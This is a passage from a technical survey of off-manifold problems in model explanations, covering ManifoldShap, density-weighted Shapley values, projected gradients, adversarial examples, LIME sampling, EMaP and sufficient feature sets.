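Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise. Blöbaum and Minorics had also written the paper with Janzing, and the new method, ManifoldShap, keeps the intervention. It then discards any resulting input outside a chosen set Z:

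$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\mathbb{1}(X\in Z)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]}{P\big(X\in Z\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big)}.$$

The indicator 𝟙(X ∈ Z) is 1 for inputs inside Z and 0 for the rest. Z can be any region of interest that contains the input being explained. In practice, one splices records as under the marginal rule, discards the splices outside Z, and averages the model's output over those that remain. This assumes, as Janzing and colleagues do, that intervening on one input does not change the others.

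Taufiq and colleagues give two general definitions of Z. The density version keeps every point where the data's probability density p exceeds a threshold ε:

$$D_\epsilon=\{x: p(x)>\epsilon\}.$$

Typical densities vary enormously between datasets, so a sensible ε is hard to guess. The mass version starts instead from the share α of the data that Z should contain, such as 99.9 percent, and uses the highest threshold that still keeps that share:

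$$P_\alpha=D_{\epsilon(\alpha)}, \qquad \epsilon(\alpha)=\sup\{\epsilon\ge 0: P(X\in D_\epsilon)\ge\alpha\}.$$

No set that holds as much of the data has a smaller volume.

To see what the restriction does, take the example again, with an intervention that leaves the other input alone. With x2 = 1 known, the marginal rule allows every value of x1, while ManifoldShap allows only values that keep the pair inside Z. For the mass version, the results are:

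| Share of data in Z | Allowed x1 when x2 = 1 | Value with only x2 known | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | any | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.9% | −1.04 to 2.74 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 90% | −0.15 to 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.52 to 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

As Z shrinks, the attributions move from the marginal values towards the conditional ones. Even a region containing 99.9 percent of the data gives the unused feature 13 percent of the credit, because the region excludes more low values of x1 than high ones.

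In return, ManifoldShap protects explanations against changes to the model outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues prove this in two forms. The first uses a definition of robustness by Yeh and colleagues, which allows two models to differ a lot where data are rare but only a little where data are common. If the difference times the density never exceeds δ, then ManifoldShap's v(S), with Z = D_ε, changes by at most δ/ε. Lowering ε enlarges Z and weakens the guarantee. The second form applies to any Z. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, then v(S) differs by at most δ, however much the models disagree elsewhere.

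They also prove that the marginal, conditional and density-weighted rules all lack this second guarantee. This is a weaker objection to the conditional rule than it seems, because a test set of reasonable size would expose the model used in the proof. The proof adds a huge constant K to the output outside Z, where a little of the data still lies. With 0.1 percent of the data outside Z and K equal to a million, the average output rises by 1,000. The marginal rule also uses inputs that never occur, so changes to the model that no test set can reveal can still affect its results.

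Among the distributions that satisfy the guarantee on Z, ManifoldShap uses one that is as close as possible to the purely interventional one, measured by total variation distance (half the total absolute difference between the two densities). But an unused feature is certain to get zero credit only if Z is a box, in which each feature's permitted range is the same whatever the others are. Correlated data fill a slanted ellipse instead, so x2 can get some credit even though f doesn't use it. Taufiq and colleagues defend this credit by arguing that nobody can distinguish f, from inside Z, from a function that equals f there and 0 elsewhere, and that function depends on x2.

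At a correlation of 0.99, Z became so narrow that ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional rule. For the two thermometers, whose readings are always equal, an intervention on one has no chance of landing on the diagonal, so the formula is undefined. If Z were a very thin band around the diagonal, the reading (3, 3) would give each thermometer about 1.5 under model A, which is the equal split that critics of conditioning object to. The compromise works best at moderate correlations, where one feature can still change somewhat without the other.

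### The test on 500 points

Taufiq and colleagues tested four methods on the model f = x1, with a correlation of 0.85 between x1 and x2. They sampled 500 points, calculated both features' Shapley values at each point, and counted how often the unused feature x2 had the larger absolute value. They then added 5·x2 to the model's output outside a region containing 99.9 percent of the data. The original and altered models both had a test error of 0.

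Before the change, interventional values never ranked x2 first. ManifoldShap ranked it first for 4 percent of the points, density-weighted values for about 20 percent, and conditional values for more than 30 percent, consistent with the 32 percent that the formulas above imply. After the change, interventional values ranked x2 first for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap for about 10 percent, the lowest share of the four. ManifoldShap's values would not have changed if the region in its calculation had matched the unaltered region exactly, so the rise from 4 to 10 percent presumably comes from estimation errors.

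The benchmark throughout is the interventional explanation of the original model, which few defenders of conditioning would accept. The interventional values for the altered model are correct about the function, which uses x2 outside the region, but they are a poor guide to what the model does with its data.

A more practical version of the test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Taufiq and colleagues built a classifier that used only race inside Z. Outside Z, it used two invented columns that correlated with race. Interventional, conditional and density-weighted values all ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 defendants in the sample and never ranked an invented column first.

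All of this requires an estimate of Z, so it assumes the data have a region we can estimate. Taufiq and colleagues suggest using a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic inputs, a variational autoencoder, or a kernel density estimate, though the last becomes very inaccurate with many features. ManifoldShap uses the estimate only to decide whether each input is in Z, so moderate errors do limited harm. It ranked the right feature first for 79 to 81 percent of points with 50 correlated features and density estimates of widely varying quality.

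### Weighting by density

The density-weighted values in these tests come from Yeh and colleagues, who wanted protection from off-manifold behaviour without a sharp boundary. Their value function multiplies the model's output by the density of the input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}),$$

where x′ is a baseline. A version for many baselines averages this product. Outputs at unlikely inputs then count for little, and at impossible inputs for nothing.

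Taufiq and colleagues object that the result explains f·p, which can be a very different function from f. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal features, and let f = exp(x1²/2). The density is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x_1^2}{2}-\frac{x_2^2}{2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)\,p(x)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x_2^2}{2}\right).$$

The x1 terms cancel, so the density-weighted explanation assigns zero to x1 and all the credit to x2, even though the model depends only on x1. In a test on 500 points, the density-weighted values ranked x2 first for every point, while ManifoldShap ranked x1 first for over 98 percent. The features are independent here, so the weighting had no correlation to correct.

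This function is an extreme choice, since its average over normal data is infinite, but the problem also occurs in milder cases. With exp(x1²/4), whose average is finite, the unused x2 still gets about three times as much credit as x1 at the input (1, 1) when the baselines come from the data. This is consistent with Yeh and colleagues' axioms, which guarantee zero credit only to a feature that affects neither the model's output nor the density. The values add up to a difference in f·p. Explaining that difference is a coherent goal, but few people who ask about a model's output have it in mind.

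### What analysts made of the variants

Arguments about users' questions should be testable on users. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from four public datasets on health, credit and income and one private dataset of card payments. For each case, participants saw a risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. The variants shared the same layout and appeared in random order, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing. They judged whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

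Five of the variants are directly relevant to the dispute. The independent variant draws each missing feature separately, so it also breaks the correlations among them, which the marginal rule preserves. The filtered variant takes missing values only from records whose outputs fall in a chosen range, a restriction similar to XpertAI's. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 represents the average over all explanations for clarity, and the result without an explanation for confidence and accuracy.

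| Variant | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Filtered by output | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Fixed baseline of zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

Participants rated the independent variant clearest, although it produces the least realistic inputs of these data-based rules. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that people may find explanations that are true to the model easier to follow. The evidence for this is weak, because the standard errors of the clarity ratios (0.19 for the independent variant and 0.14 for the conditional one) are too large to establish a difference between the two, and the marginal variant scored no better than the conditional.

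No variant reliably improved accuracy. Conditional explanations raised confidence the most without changing accuracy, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard as a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The study used a neural network to predict the Shapley values quickly enough for fraud review, which weakens the comparison because the predictions were worse for some variants than for others. The network identified the correct top feature 82 percent of the time for the independent variant but only 63 percent for the conditional one, so participants often saw a poor approximation of the conditional values. The study left out ManifoldShap as too slow for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

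## Image gradients in directions the data never take

Shapley values test the model off the data manifold by combining parts of different records. Gradients also involve inputs off the manifold, but this is harder to see, because a tiny change to one pixel gives an image that looks the same as before but that no camera would have recorded. The gradient of an image classifier has one number per pixel, and researchers usually display it as a heat map. These maps often look like noise, possibly because most of the gradient describes the model's response to changes that never occur in the data.

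### Along the data and across it

The tangent space at a point on a smooth data manifold consists of the directions in which one can move a very short distance without leaving the manifold. Directions at right angles to all of these are orthogonal to the manifold. For the two thermometers, the tangent direction is (1, 1), where both readings rise together, and the orthogonal direction is (1, −1), where one reading rises while the other falls.

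The three models that agree when the readings are equal have different gradients, and each gradient splits into two parts:

| Model | Gradient | Tangent part | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| B: x2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| C: 2·x1 − x2 | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |

If two models give equal outputs along the line of data, their outputs also change at equal rates along it, so the tangent parts of their gradients must match. The data don't constrain the orthogonal parts.

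### What training leaves undetermined

Only one of the thermometers' two directions is orthogonal to the data. For images, nearly all directions are, provided that the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Anders and colleagues proved how much freedom this leaves. Let D be the number of input features and d the dimension of the data manifold. Take any model g with bounded slopes, and any target map hᵗ that assigns a number to every feature at every input. Then there is another model g̃ with exactly the same outputs as g on the manifold, whose gradient at every point x of the manifold satisfies

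$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i \tilde g(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\le\frac{d}{D}.$$

On this scale, every entry of the gradient of g and of the target lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Rescaling a map this way doesn't affect the relative importance of its features.

The proof uses coordinates in which the first d run along the manifold and the other D − d measure displacement away from it, so that the latter are all zero on the manifold. Within a small patch, the new model is

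$$\tilde g(x)=g(x_1,\dots,x_d,0,\dots,0)+\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}h^t_i(x_1,\dots,x_d)\,x_i.$$

The added terms are zero on the manifold, so the outputs there don't change, but the slope in each orthogonal direction i now equals the target value. A standard technique blends the patches into one smooth function and preserves both properties. In the d tangent directions, the new model has the same slopes as g, each within 1 of the target. The squared errors therefore sum to at most d, and dividing by D gives the bound.

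For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Anders and colleagues estimated d as 30, which makes the bound about 0.04. That is a loose bound, because even an empty map has a mean squared error of only 0.01 when the target marks 30 pixels at full strength and leaves the rest blank. The exact match in every orthogonal direction is the stronger part of the result. For the thermometers, the bound of one half is useless, but the exact match still means that the gradient can be any pair (a, 1 − a).

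So two models could agree on every photograph ever taken and still have almost completely different gradient maps. The theorem also means that someone could deliberately make a model's explanations misleading without changing its accuracy.

A proof that such models exist doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved something close to this for a simple kind of network, with one hidden layer and data in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs. These all lie in the subspace, so the orthogonal part of the weights keeps its random starting values. If a share s of the neurons is active for an input, then with high probability the orthogonal part of the gradient has a length of at least

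$$\sqrt{\frac{s\,(D-d)}{2D}}.$$

This is 0.47 when half the neurons are active and 90 percent of directions are orthogonal to the data. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones during training, shrinks this leftover.

### Projecting the gradient

The remedy that Anders and colleagues propose is to remove the orthogonal part. If q₁, …, q_d are unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the tangent space at x, the projected explanation is

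$$\hat h(x)=P\,\nabla g(x),\qquad P=\sum_{i=1}^{d}q_i q_i^{\top}.$$

All models that agree on the manifold have the same projected gradient, which for A, B and C is (0.5, 0.5).

The tangent space must be estimated first. One method finds the training images nearest to the input and fits a flat d-dimensional surface through them. Anders and colleagues used it for handwritten digits and small clothing images, where the neighbours are slight variations of the input. It failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, because the nearest photographs by pixel distance were not variations of the input.

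For CIFAR-10, Anders and colleagues trained an autoencoder instead. A slight change to one of its codes moves the decoded image in a direction learned from real photographs. They used the d directions in which the image moves most (the leading singular vectors of the decoder's matrix of derivatives) as the tangent space. The process took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, with a separate autoencoder for each class. They call the task "expensive and challenging" for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their mathematical justification also assumes an autoencoder that reconstructs every image perfectly.

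Integrated Gradients is harder to repair, because most of its path from baseline to input lies off the manifold, where there is no tangent space to project onto. Anders and colleagues used the tangent space at the input for the whole path, which worked better in practice. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, choose the baseline to make the result as tangential as possible. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) contrasts two methods that bend the path. One uses a generative model to keep the path near realistic images. The other, which the paper proposes, bends the path according to the gradients of the model under study. It needs no generative model, but it does not constrain the path to stay near the data.

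Projected maps are usually less noisy, but like conditional Shapley values they give the unused x2 half the credit in model A. The equal split depends on the units. If the second thermometer shows Fahrenheit, its reading rises by 1.8 whenever the first rises by 1, and the projected gradient of model A is about (0.24, 0.42). When the temperature rises by one degree Celsius, x1 then accounts for 0.24 of the change in output and x2 for 0.42 × 1.8, or 0.76. Pixels share a common scale, so this is less of a problem for images than for tables.

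### How closely gradients follow image data

If the orthogonal part of a gradient is mostly left over from initialisation, attributions with less of it should make more sense to people. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested this on five image datasets: handwritten digits, handwritten characters including letters, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and photographs of retinas. They scored each attribution by dividing the length of its tangent part by the length of the whole attribution. A completely tangential attribution scores 1, and a random one scores about √(d/D).

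The tangent spaces of real images are unknown, so Bordt and colleagues also created a dataset whose tangent spaces they knew. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used its decoder to generate new digits from codes of ten numbers. These digits lie exactly on a ten-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels, and a random attribution scores about 0.1. For CIFAR-10, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions of the photographs, with codes of 144 numbers, so the CIFAR-10 result applies to slightly simplified pictures.

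The raw gradient was better aligned with the data than a random vector on every dataset, but only slightly on some. Its alignment averaged 0.31 on the generated digits, which leaves about 90 percent of its squared length (1 − 0.31²) orthogonal to the data. For the CIFAR-10 gradients in a user study, the average was 0.27, compared with about 0.22 for a random vector.

Other attribution methods generally did better, though the best one varied. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, was best on the generated digits (0.40) and on CIFAR-10. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, was best on the handwritten characters and both medical datasets. SmoothGrad also improved on the raw gradient when Bordt and colleagues enlarged the generated digits to 256 by 256 pixels, but not at the original size. They concluded that SmoothGrad's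 ranking depends partly on the number of pixels. Some of the gain from Input × Gradient may come from the multiplication itself, which removes attributions from black background pixels that are the same in every digit.

In the user study, participants compared pairs of attributions without knowing what they were. When asked which better highlighted the object in CIFAR-10 images, they preferred Input × Gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons and the raw gradient in 36. For pairs of digit attributions whose alignment differed only slightly (0.38 against 0.32 on average), they found the better-aligned one more structured in 315 of 600 comparisons and the other in 143. Participants judged only appearance and had no way to tell whether an attribution matched the model.

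Another test, remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. On the generated digits, a ranking taken from the tangent space alone did better than every attribution method, even though it contains no information about the model. This result is a reason to doubt that the test measures faithfulness, and it shows how much of an attribution's apparent quality can come from the data.

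Adversarial training improved alignment on every dataset that Bordt and colleagues tested it on. It trains a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes, so that small alterations no longer cause them. On the generated digits, it raised the gradient's average score from 0.31 to 0.68. In ordinary training, alignment starts at the random level and rises quickly, then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoids this decline, but a score of 0.68 still leaves more than half of the gradient's squared length orthogonal.

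High accuracy does not guarantee that a model's gradients align with the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues proved that, for some classification problems, a classifier with no test errors has a tangential gradient for nearly half of the data and an orthogonal gradient for nearly all the rest.

They present alignment as a necessary condition for a good explanation, reasoning that orthogonal attributions point to changes that produce unnatural images, which people cannot interpret. Alignment is not sufficient, because a randomly chosen tangent direction scores a perfect 1 but has nothing to do with the model. Randomising the model's weights would not change such an attribution, so it would fail one of the standard sanity checks for explanations. The claim of necessity is more debatable. In the abstract of the published workshop version, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*,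 Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) propose alignment as "a criterion" for "perceptually-aligned" explanations, which is a weaker claim and fits the user study better.

### Models that ignore off-manifold noise

Adversarial training changes the model, which suggests an alternative to correcting the explanation afterwards. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected the alignment of gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that random noise orthogonal to the manifold has little effect on the output. Their measure is the expected squared change in output from the orthogonal part of the noise, divided by the expected squared change from all of it. For very small noise u, the output changes by about ∇f · u, so the ratio becomes

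$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\to\;\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the gradient's squared length that is orthogonal to the data, so off-manifold robustness and tangential gradients are the same property when the noise is small. The ratio is 0.5 for models A and B, 0.9 for model C, and zero for the average of the two readings.

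Robust training tends to produce models like that average. A common version penalizes the length of the gradient. Every model that fits the thermometer data must have the tangent part (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty can reduce only the orthogonal part without harming the predictions. The average has no orthogonal part, so its gradient is the shortest of any model that fits the data.

Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate the tangent spaces. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of the same size. Increasing the penalty at first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity, while accuracy held up. Beyond some point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at intermediate penalties,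 as measured by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, a generative model that estimates how to make an image more typical of its class. Srinivas and colleagues did not rigorously prove that robust training of deep networks must behave this way.

Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the data manifold is too large a target. A photograph of a dog stays realistic if the lawn behind it turns a different green, so the tangent space includes changes to the lawn. When the background is independent of the label, an ideal classifier ignores it. They proved that the gradient of such a classifier lies on what they call the signal manifold, which covers only the parts of the image that carry information about the label. In a test on digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added, a standard network already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and a robust network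 reacted much less still. Projecting onto the data manifold would keep any sensitivity to realistic changes in the lawn or the letter. That is useful if the model wrongly relies on the background, but it means that a tangential attribution need not concern the object.

### What projection hides

Adversarial examples show how strongly standard networks react to off-manifold changes. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change, often invisible to people, that makes the model give a wrong answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3 percent.

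Most adversarial changes point away from the data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used an artificial dataset of circles with a known manifold and found that nearly all adversarial changes were within 20 degrees of a direction orthogonal to the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) projected adversarial images of handwritten characters back onto the data manifold and almost always recovered the original image. In the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied, a small change orthogonal to the data can flip the predictions for many inputs at once if the orthogonal directions outnumber the neurons by enough.

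A projected gradient reveals none of this, because it predicts no change in output when the input changes only in an orthogonal direction. Suppose small errors make the thermometers read 3.1 and 2.9 instead of 3 and 3. The projected gradient predicts an output of 3 for all three models, but model C returns 3.3, as its full gradient, (2, −1), predicts. To know how a model will respond to a faulty sensor, a new camera or an attacker, we therefore need the part of the gradient that projection removes.

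Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection and argue that an attribution unrelated to the data isn't an explanation, even if the model reacts strongly to the features it marks. This view is reasonable for someone asking which visible parts of a photograph made it look like a frog. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), which splits adversarial changes in the same way, gives this view some support. In its example of a plane, the on-manifold part visibly changes the plane, so a person can see what it does. But the argument is about what people can interpret, and a model's sensitivity is a fact about the model even if nobody can interpret it. One compromise is to show the projected map together with the share of the gradient that the projection removed. For model C, this would be 90 percent of the squared length, which would clearly warn readers that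 the map leaves out most of the gradient.

Most image classifiers would need the warning. Salvatore and colleagues took random noise images and adjusted them until the network was more than 90 percent confident of a given class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. The figure partly reflects the method, since random noise already varies in every dimension. However, among the 18 networks they compared, the more robust ones had lower figures, though even the most robust were still far from the figure for real images.

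### Gradients that reveal nothing about the data

Anders and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour on the data barely constrains its gradient. Günther and colleagues proved a converse, that a gradient does not constrain the model's behaviour on the data at all. For example, the one-feature models f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differ by more than 0.001, but at x = 0 their slopes are 1 and 11. Someone who knows only that the slope at x = 0 is 11 can infer almost nothing about the outputs elsewhere.

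The result depends on which functions the user considers possible. If these include all differentiable functions, knowing the gradient at an input doesn't rule out any set of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Bending a function in a neighbourhood of the input too small to contain any of the sample can give it any gradient there without changing its predictions on the sample. The result also holds for the class of all polynomials and for functions with bounded gradients. In this theorem the data fill the input space, so there are no directions orthogonal to them and projection would change nothing.

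SHAP uses outputs from much further away, but Günther and colleagues proved a similar result for its marginal version on decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with that input. With continuous features, a random sample almost never contains such a point. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions on the sample and still have the required scores. This holds even for sums of single-feature trees, for which SHAP exactly recovers each feature's contribution. A tree of limited depth has fewer leaves, at most eight for a depth of three, so SHAP scores do rule out some predictions.

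Adding more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. However, these results concern only what the user can rule out with certainty. An explanation might still make some predictions less likely, given how training usually turns out. The framework covers only tabular data, though Günther and colleagues see a link to the finding that robust image models have clearer gradients.

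A gradient becomes informative once the user also knows how quickly it can change. If moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr, a straight-line prediction from the gradient is wrong by at most βr²/2 at that distance. With β = 2, the error is at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 but can reach 1 at a distance of 1.

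## The inputs a local explanation must hold for: fitted lines and logical rules

A gradient describes a model at a single input, and predictions based on it can get worse farther from that input. Two other kinds of local explanation cover a whole set of inputs. LIME fits a line to the model's outputs near the case being explained. A logical rule lists some of the case's features and guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every possible input that shares them, so the guarantee depends on which inputs count as possible.

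### How LIME fits a line

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain how a classifier labelled a ten-word review, LIME picks a number at random, keeps that many randomly chosen words, deletes the rest and runs the classifier on what is left. It does this many times and then finds the line g that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

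where f is the classifier, D is the distance between an altered copy z and the original x, and Ω penalises complicated lines. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The weights limit the influence of distant copies but don't depend on whether a copy is realistic. For tables, LIME draws each column separately, using Gaussian noise for numbers and training-data frequencies for categories, so it can combine values that never occur together.

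### What different neighbours did to the line

Burger measured how much the sampling changes the fitted line. The model was a random forest that predicted income class from census records with six features: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Burger explained its predictions for 250 people, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data.

For each person, Burger found the 150 most similar training records and drew a reference sample of 1,500 neighbours from them with replacement. Three other samples kept the same values but shuffled some or all of the columns, which broke up the combinations of values. Another sample came from LIME's own generator. Burger used LIME's fitting step to fit a line to each sample, then scored the line on the 50 most similar records from a held-out set.

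To measure realism, Burger calculated each neighbour's distance to its 15 nearest real records. A neighbour counted as unusual if this distance exceeded that of 90 percent of a separate set of real records. The table compares each sample with the reference, which had an error of 0.0064 and 4.2 percent unusual neighbours.

| Neighbours | Top feature changed | Distance between coefficients | Squared error | Unusual |
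|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Numbers shuffled | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.0064 | 4.4% |
| Categories shuffled | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own generator | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.0172 | 35.9% |

Drawing the real records a second time changed the top feature for 8 percent of people, so chance alone accounts for that much instability. Shuffling the neighbours' values roughly doubled that share but left the fitted line's error almost the same. Two lines can predict the forest about equally well and still disagree about which feature matters most. This was a mild test because the shuffled neighbours were almost as realistic as the real ones. The 150 nearest records probably share many values already, so swapping values among them seldom creates an unrealistic person.

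LIME's generator made a much bigger difference, but it also samples at a different scale, so Burger doesn't attribute all of it to unrealistic combinations. The scoring also favours the reference sample, since the scoring data and the reference sample both consist of nearby real records.

A sampler can also preserve the correlations in the data and still produce impossible records. In another test, on five numerical census features, Gaussian noise broke a physical constraint in about 73 percent of records, whether or not it preserved the correlations. If someone has no capital gains or losses, noise makes each figure negative half the time, although neither can be negative.

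### Scoring the line at real inputs

The usual score for local lines is neighbourhood fidelity. It starts from a real input x, samples altered inputs x′ around it, and tests the line for x at those altered inputs:

$$NF=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x')-g_x(x'))^2\big].$$

Here D is the distribution of the data and N_x is the neighbourhood of x. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proposed mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, which swaps the two roles:

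$$MNF=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big].$$

The lines fitted around nearby altered inputs are now tested at the real input. Both scores measure error, so lower is better. Li and colleagues argue that features usually depend on each other and that models can behave erratically away from their training data. A line that fits Gaussian neighbours well may therefore fit real inputs poorly.

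The two scores can disagree. For the two thermometers that always show the same temperature, the line "x1" explains model C, 2·x1 − x2, with an error of x1 − x2. This is zero for every real reading, so the mirrored score is a perfect 0. If the neighbours add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each reading, ordinary neighbourhood fidelity gives a mean squared error of 0.5. The mirrored score tests whether the line predicts the model on real data, but not whether its coefficients are right, because the data don't determine them.

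Minimising the mirrored score involves sampling real inputs, giving more weight to those near the case, and fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. This needs no artificial inputs, but a narrow neighbourhood may contain only a few real ones. A line fitted to so few points can match them closely and still predict the model's outputs poorly on new inputs.

Li and colleagues proved a bound on this failure. It contains a factor that ranges from 1, when the neighbourhoods of all m records coincide, to √m, when none of them overlap. They also fitted lines to neural networks on several regression datasets. Widening the neighbourhoods always increased the error on the records used for fitting, but over some range of widths it reduced the error on new records. The bound is of little use for images, because their neighbourhoods hardly overlap at practical sizes.

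A neighbourhood can also be too wide or the wrong shape. In *Local Interpretation Methods to Machine Learning*, Botari, Izbicki and de Carvalho (2019) generated points along a spiral and trained a decision tree to use each point's two coordinates to predict its distance along the curve. At (0, 14.5) the spiral runs almost horizontally, so this distance depends on x1 and changes by about 1 for each unit of x1. The next turn of the spiral is about 6 units further out, and the distance along the curve there is more than 100 greater.

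Ordinary Gaussian neighbours also landed between the turns, where the tree had no data. The fitted line gave x2 a weight of 2.46 and x1 a weight of −0.92, so x2 wrongly looked more important than x1. When Botari and colleagues kept only the neighbours inside an estimated outline of the data, the weights became 0.33 for x2 and −0.96 for x1. The explanations also became more stable. Across this point and three nearby points, the weight of x2 ranged from 1.47 to 3.91 with ordinary neighbours and from 0.07 to 0.39 with restricted ones. An outline is much easier to estimate for two features than for hundreds, and they left tests on real datasets for later.

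### Moving across the data on purpose

Vu, Mai and Thai (2025), in *EMaP*, recommend nearly the opposite. Their method generates random noise, subtracts the part that runs along the data, and adds only the orthogonal part to the input. They want to preserve the dataset's shape, as measured by the distances between its points. If two points are 10 units apart and each moves by 1, moving along the line that joins them can change the distance to 8 or 12, while moving at right angles to it can increase the distance to only about 10.2. Vu and colleagues proved that, for small enough moves, the worst distortion from moving along the data is at least as large as any distortion from moving orthogonally.

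Moves along the data can also produce inputs in gaps where there is no data. If the data form a letter C and the model's output rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the output is erratic for inputs in the gap between the ends. The same happens between the turns of the spiral.

Vu and colleagues also argue that inputs on the manifold contain too little information to fit a line. If the data lie along a line that the model's decision boundary crosses, inputs on that line show where the boundary crosses it but not at what angle. In the thermometer example, EMaP would change (3, 3) to inputs such as (3.1, 2.9), where models A, B and C return 3.1, 2.9 and 3.3. Lines fitted to such outputs can distinguish the models. However, Li and colleagues' reasoning implies that these outputs have no bearing on the model's task. EMaP preserves the shape of the dataset, but the individual inputs can still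 be unrealistic because it moves every one of them off the manifold.

Vu and colleagues tested EMaP on four sets of product reviews, using classifiers whose relevant words they already knew. EMaP found those words with better precision and recall than LIME. It also did better on handwritten digits and clothing images, where they measured how often a prediction stayed the same after noise was added to all the pixels outside the explanation. Another test involved an attack in which a biased model detects an explainer's artificial inputs and passes them to a harmless substitute. Detectors recognised EMaP's inputs much less often than LIME's.

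The orthogonal directions probably do not explain the results on images. EMaP treats the digits as having only two or three dimensions, so it removes at most 3 of 784 directions from the noise. If the noise is spread evenly over the pixels, this removes less than half a percent of its squared length. EMaP also adds altered copies of other training images and measures distances on a low-dimensional map of the data, and these changes probably account for most of the improvement.

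### Rules that hold for every completion

A fitted line may be wrong at any particular input, but a logical rule has to be right at every input it covers. Let x be the case to explain, f the classifier and F the input space. A set S of features is sufficient if

$$\forall y\in F:\quad \big(y_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S\big)\;\Rightarrow\; f(y)=f(x).$$

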